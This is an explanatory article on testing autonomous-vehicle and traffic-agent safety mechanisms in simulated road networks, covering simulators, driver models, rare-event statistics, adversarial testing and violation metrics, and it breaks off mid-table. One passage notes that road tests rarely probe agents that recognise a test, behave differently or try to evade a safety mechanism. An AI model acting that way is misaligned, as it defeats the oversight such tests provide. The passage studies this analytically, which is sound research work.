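# Simulated road networks as test beds for the safety of autonomous vehicles and traffic agents

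## What does a safety study on a simulated road network consist of?

A simulated road network is a computer model of roads, junctions and the traffic on them. Traffic engineers use such models to plan roads and time traffic lights. Researchers who work on autonomous vehicles, and some who study artificial agents more generally, use them to test safety. These researchers let software make decisions on the simulated road and count how often it breaks limits they set. Most of the limits come from ordinary driving, such as not hitting anyone, not crossing on red and not following too closely.

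In this field, an *agent* is any simulated decision-maker on the network, such as a vehicle, a traffic-light controller, a traveller who picks a route or a road manager who sets tolls. A *safety mechanism* is any component or training method meant to keep an agent within its limits, and a *constraint violation* is an event or state that those limits forbid. In the basic experiment, researchers run the same agent in the same traffic with and without the mechanism and compare the violations.

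### The parts of a study

*Flow* (Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2017) splits a traffic experiment into modules that a researcher can swap one at a time, including the road network, the actors, what each actor observes, the rule by which it acts, the measures and the starting state. Most safety studies have much the same parts, sometimes under other names.

The road map sets out the lanes, their lengths and how they connect. Some maps are simple. Wu and colleagues began with a single-lane ring, 220 to 270 m around, with 22 cars on it. Others come from OpenStreetMap, the free world map that volunteers maintain. *Enhancing SUMO simulator for simulation based testing and validation of autonomous vehicles* (Kusari, Li and colleagues, 2021) used the highways around Ann Arbor and the streets of downtown Orlando. The traffic demand specifies which vehicles enter, where and when they enter, and where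 they are going. *Towards Robust On-Ramp Merging via Augmented Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a study of merging, used a demand of 1,440 vehicles per hour per lane, or one every 2.5 seconds.

The agent under test shares the road with background drivers. If that agent is a vehicle, it is called the *ego vehicle*. Geller, Becker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture* that engineers usually model the ego vehicle in high detail and the background drivers with simplified rules.

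The next part of the study is the safety mechanism. It can be a *shield*, which checks each action the agent proposes and replaces the unsafe ones, or a change to how the agent learns. The study also needs a comparison run without the mechanism, because a low crash count may only mean that the traffic was easy. The measures have to cover more than crashes, because a car can avoid crashing by never leaving the ramp. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call this the "freezing robot" problem in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*. Studies therefore report travel time or completed trips as well as violations.

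Finally, researchers repeat the runs with different random seeds. A seed is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, so the same seed reproduces the same run and a new one gives new traffic. *RACE-SM* (2024), another merging study, used a new seed at every reset to change when vehicles appeared, so that the agent could not memorise one pattern of traffic. Training is also random, so *URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for route choice, set one seed for the environment and another for the learning. The number of runs also matters, because a policy that crashes in one merge out of a hundred has about a 60% chance of getting through 50 test merges without a crash.

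### Agents that learn

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it observes. Some policies are hand-written. Many are neural networks that researchers train by *reinforcement learning*, in which the agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions which led to more reward become more likely.

The mathematical frame for this is the *Markov decision process*. Wu and colleagues define it as a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, a reward function, a distribution of starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a time horizon. The agent's task is to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, the sum of rewards over the run, with later rewards discounted by γ. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only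 on the present state and action.

Traffic fits the framework easily. In *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Autonomy Intersections* (2021), the state consists of the positions, speeds and other data of all vehicles on the network, and the action is the set of accelerations of the automated vehicles. Researchers don't write down the transition probabilities, because the algorithm can learn from the next states that the simulator produces. Real agents rarely see the full state, so many studies use the *partially observable* version, which adds a set of observations. The automated car on Wu and colleagues' ring observed only its own speed and the relative speed and position of the car ahead.

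A study can include safety as a penalty in the reward, but Li and colleagues argue that a policy which maximises a weighted sum of safety and speed may give up some safety for enough speed. They instead use a *constrained* Markov decision process, which has a separate cost function and limits the expected total cost. *How to Learn from Risk* (2022) sets the cost to 1 at a time step in which the agent crashes and 0 otherwise. If the run ends at the crash and costs are not discounted, the expected total cost is the probability of crashing, so the limit is a maximum crash rate. Li and colleagues also add a shield, because a limit on the average cost still allows individual runs to end badly.

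### How the background cars drive

In many of these studies the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for a driver's acceleration behind another car. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. With their optional extra jam-distance term set to zero, as they set it themselves, the model is:

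acceleration = a × (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (g/s)²)

g = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Three of the quantities change from moment to moment: the car's speed v, the bumper-to-bumper gap s to the car in front, and the approach rate Δv, which is the car's speed minus the leader's. The quantity g is the gap the driver wants. The rest are fixed traits of the driver, set here to the values Wu and colleagues used.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
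|---|---|---|
| v₀ | speed the driver would choose on an empty road | 30 m/s |
| T | time gap the driver wants to the car ahead | 1 s |
| s₀ | gap the driver keeps in standing traffic | 2 m |
| a | maximum acceleration | 1 m/s² |
| b | comfortable braking | 1.5 m/s² |
| δ | how sharply acceleration fades near v₀ | 4 |

The term (v/v₀)^δ reduces acceleration as the car nears its preferred speed v₀. The term (g/s)² makes the driver brake when the actual gap s is small compared with the desired gap g. On an empty road s is huge, so the braking term is close to zero and the car speeds up until it reaches v₀.

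A car is travelling at 20 m/s, 40 m behind a leader travelling at 18 m/s, so Δv is 2 m/s. The desired gap is 2 + 20 × 1 + (20 × 2)/(2√1.5) = 2 + 20 + 16.3 = 38.3 m. The speed term is (20/30)⁴ = 0.20 and the braking term is (38.3/40)² = 0.92. The acceleration is therefore 1 − 0.20 − 0.92 = −0.12 m/s², so the car slows slightly.

Suppose a car from an on-ramp then merges into the gap, also at 18 m/s, only 20 m ahead. The desired gap stays at 38.3 m, but the braking term quadruples to 3.67 and the acceleration drops to −2.87 m/s². Over a time step of 0.1 s, the following car's speed falls to 19.71 m/s and the gap shrinks by about 17 cm. The simulator then repeats the calculation with the new values.

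That braking is far harder than necessary. At a closing speed of 2 m/s and a gap of 20 m, steady braking of 0.1 m/s² would prevent contact. The simulated driver brakes nearly thirty times as hard to restore the preferred distance, and starts at once, with no reaction delay or lapse of attention. Treiber and colleagues list the model's freedom from accidents among its advantages, and this suits the study of jams. In a safety test, however, it means that an agent can cut in too closely without causing a collision. The model covers only a single lane, so simulators pair it with a separate model for lane changes.

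Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly, in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, that rule-based models of this kind capture aggregate traffic but struggle to reproduce how much individual drivers vary. One remedy is to give every background car its own parameters. Kusari and colleagues estimated the IDM's parameters from recorded driving in Ann Arbor and drew each simulated driver's values from those estimates. The estimates are uncertain, though, as their mean for the smallest gap on highways was 63.9 m, compared with 7.0 m in an earlier calibration they cite. The other remedy is to replace the formula with driver models learned from data. These can look very realistic for a few seconds, but their errors may accumulate over longer runs, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*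 (2025).

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an *open-loop* test, the driving software receives a recorded scene and plans a path, and the researcher measures how far the plan is from the path the human driver took. The software's decisions don't affect what happens next in the recording. In a *closed-loop* test, the software's actions move the vehicle, the simulation advances, and the software has to respond to the new situation.

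An open-loop test does not show how small errors would build up, because each new frame starts from the human driver's position. It also penalizes safe plans that differ from the human's, such as waiting where the human overtook. In *nuPlan*, Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues (2021) judged distance from a recording unsuitable for evaluating long-term planning and built a closed-loop benchmark on 1,500 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore.

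Closed-loop tests differ in how the other cars behave. The nuPlan challenge, described in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), scored each entry in open loop, in closed loop with non-reactive cars, and in closed loop with reactive cars. Non-reactive cars repeat their recorded tracks, so an ego vehicle that brakes earlier than the original driver may be hit from behind by a car that any human would have stopped. In the reactive mode, the IDM controls the other cars. Entries with learned components did relatively well in open loop, while the best closed-loop entry was mostly rule-based. That ranking depended partly on the background drivers, since the advantage of rule-based planners did not carry over when *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the IDM cars with learned ones.

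### Kinds of simulator

No simulator computes everything, and the choice of one decides which violations a study can detect at all.

*Microscopic traffic simulators* move every vehicle individually by car-following and lane-changing rules. The most widely used open-source one is SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), which can handle the roads of a whole city and lets an outside program read the traffic and control vehicles through an interface called TraCI. Flow, the framework of Wu and colleagues, connects SUMO to libraries for reinforcement learning. SUMO does not model cameras or tyres. An agent in it normally gets the other cars' coordinates directly from the simulator, so a study in SUMO cannot show what happens when the software fails to see a pedestrian. Users may also have to set physical limits themselves. In the package that Kusari and colleagues built on SUMO, the ego vehicle could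 stop faster than any real car unless the user caps its acceleration. Simulating a whole city is also slow. Akman and colleagues estimate that a single run of a real-size city can take hours, and the learning algorithms they tested often need millions of runs.

*3D simulators with sensors* fill in much of what SUMO omits. CARLA, also open-source, draws streets, weather and daylight with a video-game engine. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) lists simulated cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) among its sensors, and friction and suspension in its vehicle physics. A study can therefore test the whole chain from image to steering. This takes more computing time, and the better graphics do little to make the other traffic behave more realistically. Rahmani and colleagues put CARLA with SUMO among the tools that typically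 rely on simple rules or replayed tracks for that behaviour.

*Lighter driving simulators*, which give up visual detail and city-scale traffic, are used mainly for training. *MetaDrive* (2021) introduced one that can assemble endless road layouts and import recorded scenes. The simulator includes tasks for safe exploration, in which the agent must avoid accidents while it is still learning.

*Replay simulators*, such as nuPlan and Waymax, from the robotaxi company Waymo, start from recordings of real traffic. *Waymax* (2023) reports using more than 250 hours of driving in dense urban areas. The scenes are real, but the software under test receives the positions of other road users instead of raw camera images. Recordings also contain few crashes, so the dangerous moments that a safety study most needs are scarce.

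In *day-long travel models*, the agent is the traveller. Each simulated person in MATSim (Multi-Agent Transport Simulation) has a plan for the day's activities and the trips between them. The program runs the day, scores every plan, lets some people change theirs and runs the day again. Vehicles wait in queues on each stretch of road and do not follow one another metre by metre, so the model can show who would use a closed road or avoid a toll but not how close two cars came to colliding. Akman and colleagues combine the two levels by having travellers choose a route once per simulated day and using SUMO to calculate how long each trip takes.

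A newer group of simulators, which includes the Waymo World Model, uses a learned model to generate the scene. Rahmani and colleagues warn that such scenes can look convincing yet respond wrongly once the ego vehicle departs from what the recorded driver did.

### A merge from start to finish

A car joining a main road from an on-ramp is one of the most common small set-ups. *Autonomous Vehicle Decision and Control through Reinforcement Learning with Traffic Flow Randomization* (Lin, Xie and Liu, 2024) describes one in enough detail to follow.

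The map is a main road with a ramp, and the agent has control from 100 m before the merging point to 100 m after it. The main road carries about 16 vehicles per kilometre, or one every 60 m. The background cars follow one another according to the IDM and change lanes according to one of SUMO's own models. In one version of the traffic every driver has the default traits, while in another the simulation draws separate traits for each new car, including a desired time gap between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds.

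In Lin and colleagues' study, the agent controls the merging car and receives eleven numbers every 0.1 s. Ten of them give the speed and distance to the merging point for each of five vehicles. These are the merging car and four vehicles on the main road, the two ahead of the merging car's projected position there and the two behind it. The eleventh number is the merging car's acceleration. The agent then outputs a new acceleration between −4.5 and 2.5 m/s². SUMO applies it, moves the other cars and returns the next eleven numbers.

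The agent receives a reward of +1 for reaching the end of the zone, −1 for a collision and −0.5 for coming to a stop. It receives smaller penalties for being off-centre between the cars in front and behind, for forcing the car behind to brake, and for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The jerk penalty is at most 0.015 per step as long as jerk stays within the permitted maximum. Ignoring discounting, the penalty for a collision therefore equals that for about 67 steps, or less than seven seconds, of driving at the maximum permitted jerk. By choosing these values, the designer judges how much rough driving is as bad as a collision, perhaps without realising it.

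Training ran for 200,000 steps, or about five and a half hours of simulated driving. With SUMO's own traffic, this took roughly an hour on a desktop computer. The researchers then tested the trained policy in 1,000 merges and counted a merge as a success if it ended without a collision.

Lin and colleagues wanted to compare kinds of background traffic, so their design has no separate safety mechanism. To turn it into a safety study, a researcher would add one between the policy and SUMO, such as the filter in *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic* (Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues, 2021), which removes unsafe actions at every step. The researcher would train one agent with the filter and one without, then test both on the same seeds and record collisions, near misses, time to merge and how often the filter blocked an action. Another test of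 the first agent with the filter switched off would be worthwhile, because only that test would show whether the agent had learned to avoid unsafe actions or had relied on the filter to block them.

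## Why test safety mechanisms on simulated roads?

Kusari and colleagues give three reasons for testing driving software in simulation: control over the conditions, repeatability and scale. Liang and Zheng (2025), in *MARL-OT*, add that researchers can create dangerous situations without endangering anyone. Roads also have written rules and force agents with different aims to share space. Each of these advantages has a limit that affects how to read the results.

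### Harmless crashes and repeatable traffic

On a public road, a trained operator usually sits behind the wheel and takes over when the software seems about to fail. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes how developers then work out whether the car would have crashed. In a simulation, they can let the run continue and see whether it crashes. This matters most for agents that learn by trial and error, because they often have to crash many times before they learn to avoid crashing.

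The drawback of simulation is that its crashes produce no injuries to count. Real collisions vary widely in severity. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, Waymo estimates that in 41% of its driverless cars' reported collisions, no vehicle's speed changed by 1 mph or more. A simulation study that counts every contact as one collision gives a bump like this the same weight as a fatal crash.

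Repeatability allows a much more precise comparison. Suppose an agent crashes in 20 of 1,000 runs without a safety mechanism and in 12 of 1,000 runs with it. If the two sets of runs had different traffic, a difference of 8 could easily be luck. If they used the same seeds, the researcher can compare the runs pair by pair. If the mechanism prevented 8 crashes and caused none, a useless mechanism would produce such a one-sided result only once in 256 times. If it prevented 14 crashes and caused 6 new ones, the evidence is weaker, and the researcher has reason to look closely at those six.

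However, the traffic in a pair of runs is identical only until the mechanism first acts. Once it makes the car brake, the car behind brakes too, and the two runs differ more and more from then on, so a crash a minute later may have little to do with the mechanism.

Safety comparisons on real roads are much less controlled than those in simulation. Waymo can't send a human driver through the same traffic its cars met, so it compares its crash rate with police records from the counties where it operates. It adjusts those records for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the data on human mileage are annual averages.

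### Exact detection, written rules and shared space

A simulator holds the position and speed of every vehicle, so a researcher can detect a violation without cameras or witnesses. The package that Kusari and colleagues built checks at every step whether the ego vehicle has left the road or hit something, and stops the run if it has, so these events are not under-reported. However, the check is exact only for the simulated world, and someone still has to decide what counts as a violation.

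Traffic law settles part of that question in advance. Its rules on speed limits and red lights are clear enough to test against, so researchers don't have to invent a standard of good behaviour as they would for, say, a negotiating agent. But the law doesn't cover everything that matters in a safety study. Liang and Zheng list as a violation a case in which the ego vehicle reversed to get away from two cars. They note that some countries strictly prohibit reversing on the road, which implies that others do not. They also count an "abnormal" trajectory in which the ego vehicle stopped near a collision and never moved again, even after the car in front had driven far away.

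Several vehicles together can cause failures that no single vehicle would cause. In Liang and Zheng's tests, the ego vehicle coped with most single cars. But in one run, a car moved into its lane at a junction. The ego vehicle swerved left, the other car moved left as well, and two more cars on that side blocked its escape. How much researchers can learn about such conflicts depends on the background drivers. If these all follow one car-following formula with the same settings, their only goals are to keep their speed and distance.

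### The arithmetic of rare events

The strongest reason to test in simulation is that serious failures are rare, and it takes a great many trials to show that they are rare enough.

Suppose an agent has a probability p of a violation in each run, and the runs are independent. The probability of n runs without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean record is unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

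(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean runs, the violation rate could still be as high as 0.3%. In a merging study, that would be one collision in about 330 merges, and a commuter who merges twice a day would reach that many in less than six months. The rule also requires the runs to be independent, so a thousand runs with the same seed count as one.

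Kalra and Paddock apply the same calculation to real driving by treating each mile as a run. In 2013, American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or 0.0000000109 per mile. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the human one. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

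Stronger claims, such as an estimate of the death rate to within 20%, need far more driving. The relative error shrinks only with the square root of the number of deaths, so a fleet has to drive until about 96 people have died. At the death rate of human drivers, this takes 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated figures for injuries and for crashes of any kind, which are more frequent and therefore easier to measure.

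| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is no higher than the human rate, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate is 20% below the human rate* | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

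*With an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. That is almost exactly the distance in the first row of the table. At the human death rate, about three people would have died in crashes over that distance.

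However, Waymo's record does include a death. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car, as the Arizona news site tucson.com reported in *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so this one counts too. With one death instead of none, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 and the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. The human death rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo. It covers all vehicles on all American roads, while Waymo has driven mostly on city streets. It also divides a death in a two-car collision by the miles of both cars, while a single fleet's rate divides it by that fleet's miles alone, which makes the fleet look worse.

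Waymo's vehicles have now driven enough miles to compare their injury crash rate with that of human drivers. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. These are Waymo's own figures, but a smaller independent study also found a lower crash rate. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that study's result as 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for humans, over roughly 50 million miles. Differences this large take far fewer miles to establish than the 20% difference in the table.

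All of these calculations assume that the system and the way people use it stay the same. Lorenzo Strigini makes this point in an email that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. Driving software changes with every update, and its use changes when a company adds freeways or a snowy city. Strictly, the count would have to restart from zero after each change. Developers can hardly wait years after each update, but they can rerun a set of simulated tests overnight.

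Simulating faster than real time does not solve the problem by itself. Lin and colleagues' merging study ran at about five and a half times real time on a desktop computer. At that rate, and with an average driving speed of 25 mph, one such computer would take more than two centuries to simulate 275 million miles, and a thousand would take about twelve weeks. Nearly all of that driving would be uneventful. Researchers therefore make dangerous events more frequent than they are on real roads. They do this to find out how the software can fail and to estimate how often it will, which require different methods.

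### Searching for failures

A tester can find failures by treating the surrounding traffic as an opponent. Software engineers have long used *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program large numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. In a driving test, the inputs are the movements of the other cars.

Liang and Zheng's MARL-OT is a recent example. It controls three cars around the ego vehicle. The researchers first train the three cars together by reinforcement learning in an open space without roads, rewarding them for approaching and then surrounding the ego vehicle. Training takes about 15 minutes on one graphics card. The trained cars then move to a road in the MetaDrive simulator, where a set of rules translates their movements into ordinary manoeuvres such as braking or changing lanes.

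When one of the cars comes within a lane's width of the ego vehicle, a scripted pattern starts to control it. A car directly in front may slow down, brake, or move into the next lane and back. A car ahead in the next lane cuts in and then brakes, slows or changes lanes. The patterns draw on the US road safety agency's studies of what happens just before real crashes. To keep the attack plausible, the cars must also brake when they get too close to another vehicle or leave the road.

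Liang and Zheng counted a violation when at least two surrounding cars caused the ego vehicle to crash or drive in an extremely abnormal way. They compared MARL-OT with three other ways of controlling the same number of cars. The first picked manoeuvres at random. The second used a genetic algorithm, which starts from random sequences of manoeuvres, keeps those that cause violations, and mutates and recombines them. The third trained each car separately, with no reward for cooperation. In every case the ego vehicle used MetaDrive's version of the Intelligent Driver Model on a four-lane road. They gave each method 200 runs and repeated the experiment five times.

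| Control of the surrounding cars | Runs with a violation, straight road | Runs with a violation, merge |
|---|---|---|
| Random manoeuvres | 0.1% | 5.4% |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.3% | 6.7% |
| Cars trained separately | 5.2% | 11.0% |
| MARL-OT | 10.1% | 11.1% |

On the straight road, random traffic produced one violation in 1,000 runs, while MARL-OT produced about a hundred. MARL-OT needed an average of 69 runs to find its first five violations. At the merge, where the road forces the cars close together, cooperation between the attackers made almost no difference.

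The driving software was the same in every row, so none of these percentages is its overall failure rate. To calculate that rate, you would multiply the frequency of each situation the software can meet by the probability of failure in it, then add up the results. A search makes some situations far more frequent than they are in real traffic, and nobody records by how much. The random row also differs from real traffic, because people do not choose manoeuvres at random when they drive.

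This can badly mislead a developer who uses the count to measure progress. Suppose the software has two faults. One causes a crash in a situation that arises once in a million miles, and the other in a situation that arises once in a thousand miles. A search that is better at producing the rarer situation finds 90 crashes from the first fault and 10 from the second. Fixing the first fault removes 90% of the crashes in the test but only about 0.1% of those on the road. The count is even harder to interpret with a genetic algorithm, which reuses successful attacks, so many of the failures it finds may be variants of a single one.

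The rule of three also doesn't apply when the search finds nothing, because it needs independent runs drawn from the traffic whose risk is being estimated. Even after a thousand failed attacks, a better attacker might find a weakness.

Liang and Zheng had five experienced testers rate the realism of a sample of their violations on a scale from 1 to 5, and the median was above 4 for every type of road. The ratings support the claim that such situations could happen, but a realistic situation can still be extremely rare or impossible for any driver to escape. Liang and Zheng report that the ego vehicle sometimes could not avoid a violation even when it responded promptly.

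A search provides evidence that a fault exists, with a recording that engineers can replay. When engineers test a safety mechanism, they should run a new search against each version of the agent, because attacks developed against the unprotected agent may miss weaknesses that the mechanism introduces.

### Estimating how often failures occur

*Importance sampling* also makes dangerous events more frequent, but it tracks the increase and corrects for it afterwards.

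Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in one run out of 1,000. The ego vehicle crashes in 10% of those runs and never otherwise, so its crash rate is 1 in 10,000. A researcher who simulates 1,000 ordinary runs will probably see no crash.

Now the researcher makes the car ahead brake hard in half of the runs. Out of 1,000 runs, about 500 contain hard braking and about 50 end in a crash. The raw crash rate of 5% is 500 times too high because hard braking was 500 times as frequent as in ordinary traffic (0.5 instead of 0.001). Each crash should therefore count as only 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a crash. The estimate is then 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, which is the true rate. To get an equally precise estimate from ordinary traffic, the researcher would need about 526,000 runs.

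The method works well only if the researcher has made the right events more frequent. Suppose the ego vehicle also crashes once in every 20,000 runs without hard braking, perhaps because it misjudges a bend. The true rate is then about 1.5 in 10,000. The 500 runs without hard braking will almost certainly contain no such crash, so the estimate will stay near 1 in 10,000 and miss a third of the risk. If they do contain one, it counts as about two crashes, because the test has made runs without hard braking about half as frequent as they should be, and the estimate rises to about 21 in 10,000. The method is still correct when averaged over many repetitions, but a researcher who runs it once gets an answer that is too low or far too high.

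Real traffic has many cars, each making a decision several times a second, and it is hard to know which decisions to change. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the background vehicles to learn which ones to change. Almost every moment of recorded driving is uneventful, so a learning algorithm gets very little information about what leads to a crash. Dense reinforcement learning addresses this by removing states that have no bearing on safety from the training data. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for testing automated vehicles, this removes the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected and keeps moments such as another driver running a red light.

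The background vehicles learn from these moments when to make a hostile manoeuvre and which one. Feng and colleagues used the resulting traffic to test a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a highway track and an urban track, with the other vehicles added through augmented reality. They report that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times as efficient as testing in ordinary traffic, without biasing the estimate. If the same gain applied to measuring death rates, the 275 million miles would fall to between 2,750 and 275,000.

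"Without bias" here means only that the estimate is correct on average for the researchers' model of ordinary driving. In the example above, if real drivers brake hard once in 500 runs rather than the model's once in 1,000, the true crash rate is double the estimate. More runs would not reveal this error, which is part of the wider reality gap. The model is also incomplete. According to NSF's *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing*, the work dealt mainly with moving objects and the shape of the road, though researchers could extend it to conditions such as weather.

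Another objection, raised by Liang and Zheng, is that dense reinforcement learning takes a long time to train and uses a lot of computing power. Their own method trains in 15 minutes but doesn't produce a failure rate. The better choice depends on whether a developer wants to repair the software or decide if it is ready for the road.

### Roads as a test bed for other agents

Some researchers use traffic to study artificial agents in general, but there are good reasons to doubt that their results apply to agents that trade, negotiate or write software.

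Many of the features that make roads convenient for testing safety mechanisms also make them atypical. A shield can compare a speed with a limit or a gap with a minimum distance. A rule such as "do not mislead the customer" would be much harder to enforce, because someone would first have to turn it into something a program can check. A mechanism that enforces traffic rules perfectly may therefore leave this harder problem unsolved.

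Vehicles also have few actions to choose from. The agent in Lin and colleagues' merging study outputs one number, its acceleration, and Liang and Zheng's attacking cars choose among five manoeuvres. A shield can check all five before each step. By contrast, an agent that writes a 20-word message from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10⁸⁰ possible messages, and most of the harm a message can do depends on how someone interprets it.

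Simulated roads seldom test whether a safety mechanism can withstand deception. A merging car gains almost nothing by hiding its intentions, and the simulator records its position whatever it does. Its inputs are a handful of speeds and distances, which give it little chance to recognise a test and behave differently. A safety mechanism that works on such an agent has not been tested on one that tries to evade it. Ordinary traffic seldom gives agents a reason to deceive, so researchers who want to study deception have to add one. For example, if a junction controller gives priority to vehicles in a hurry, every vehicle has a reason to claim that it is in a hurry.

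Roads are harder than many other settings partly because a car at 20 m/s can't safely stop and ask what to do, as an agent that handles documents usually can. Liang and Zheng's attacking cars had a rule to brake when they came too close to another vehicle, but some still collided because they were already moving too fast to stop. A vehicle's safety mechanism has to act while the danger can still be avoided, so it needs to predict what other drivers will do next.

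## How is a constraint violation defined and counted?

A program must be able to check a constraint such as "don't hit anyone" using the positions, speeds and traffic signals in the simulator. The simplest checks detect a crash or a crossed line. Stricter ones measure how close an agent came to a crash, or whether it left enough room for somebody else's mistake, so two agents with the same crash record can get different results. The number of violations is then divided by a denominator to give a rate, and the choice of denominator can change which of two agents has the lower rate.

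### Collisions, road edges and red lights

Many studies treat a vehicle as a rectangle seen from above and count a collision when two rectangles overlap. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) test for overlap with the separating axis theorem in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*. According to this theorem, two rectangles are apart exactly when a straight line parallel to one of their sides fits between them. The program therefore needs to check at most four directions, whatever the angle between the vehicles.

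Other studies use the word "collision" differently. In *Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric for Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, Weng, Rao and colleagues (2020) count a collision when another road user comes within 2 m of a chosen centre point on the ego vehicle. If both vehicles are 5 m cars and the distance is measured between their centres, a rear-end crash counts only once the cars overlap by 3 m. In *DRIVE*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a planner on drone recordings of roundabout traffic and report a violation rate of 4.70% for a constraint labelled "Collision". Their equations require a distance of at least 10 m from the vehicle in front, so the label covers ordinary close following as well as crashes. The planner also scored 0.00% on a "soft" constraint, but Geng and colleagues had learned that constraint from recorded driving and built it into the planner,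 so the score shows only that the planner met its own standard.

Wang and colleagues detect when a car leaves the road by checking whether any corner of its rectangle has crossed the road edge. Checking only the centre would miss a 2 m wide car with half a metre of its body over the edge.

For traffic lights, they start from the software that scores Waymo's simulated traffic challenge. This software counts vehicles that run a red light at a junction. They also count vehicles that stay stopped when their direction has a green light. This catches agents that freeze, but the resulting rate mixes a dangerous act with a mere delay.

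Running a detector on recordings of real drivers is a useful check on its accuracy. When Wang and colleagues did this, their detector reported a collision in 5.2% of the recorded scenes, a departure from the road in 14.4% and a signal violation in 20.7%. The scenes last about eight seconds, and real drivers crash in far fewer than one in nineteen of them, so most of these collisions must come from errors in the recorded positions or vehicle sizes. A simulated collision rate of 15% should therefore be compared with the 5% that the same detector reports in real traffic.

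Even a perfect collision detector does not show who was at fault. It records the same entry for a car waiting at a red light as for the car that runs into it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) give the example of a car surrounded by others, which cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it. Their goal is therefore that an automated car should never *cause* a crash. Testing for this requires a rule about what each driver should have done before the crash.

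### Near misses

Since crashes are rare in most tests, researchers also use *surrogate safety measures*, which measure how close an encounter came to a crash. The most common is *time to collision*, the gap between two vehicles divided by how fast the gap is shrinking. If a car is 30 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s, the time to collision is 3 s.

*Required deceleration* is the steady braking that would just prevent contact, assuming the vehicle ahead keeps its speed. It equals the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap. For a gap of 30 m closing at 10 m/s, it is 10²/(2 × 30) = 1.7 m/s², which is gentle braking. A gap of 60 m closing at 20 m/s has the same time to collision, 3 s, but requires braking twice as hard, at 3.3 m/s².

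*Post-encroachment time* suits paths that cross. It is the time between one road user leaving the shared patch of road and another reaching it. If a car clears the patch at 12.0 s and a cyclist arrives at 13.2 s, the value is 1.2 s. The measure needs no prediction because the researcher reads both times from the finished run. However, it can make an emergency stop look harmless, for example when the cyclist brakes hard to avoid the car and reaches the patch four seconds after the car has left.

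Time to collision has a different weakness. Its classic form covers only motion along the road and is calculated as if all road users will keep their present speed and direction. If one car follows 2 m behind another and both travel at 30 m/s, the closing speed is zero, so the time to collision is infinite despite the short gap.

Weng and colleagues designed their metric, MPrISM, to drop the assumption of constant speed and direction. At each moment, the program works out whether the ego vehicle could still escape if another road user did its worst:

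1. It looks 0.1 s ahead. The other road user takes whatever action brings the two closest together, within the limits of its acceleration and steering, while the ego vehicle takes whatever action keeps them furthest apart.
2. If the distance still falls to 2 m or less, the program records a time to collision of 0.1 s. Otherwise it looks 0.2 s ahead, then 0.3 s, and so on up to one second.
3. It repeats this for every nearby road user and keeps the smallest value. If no attack succeeds within the second, the ego vehicle is safe at that moment.

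The method allows for only one attacker at a time and assumes that everyone else cooperates. Without that assumption, a car in dense traffic would often count as unsafe whatever it did.

Weng and colleagues then ran two drivers in SUMO on the same maps and in the same traffic.

| | Driver 1 (aggressive) | Driver 2 |
|---|---|---|
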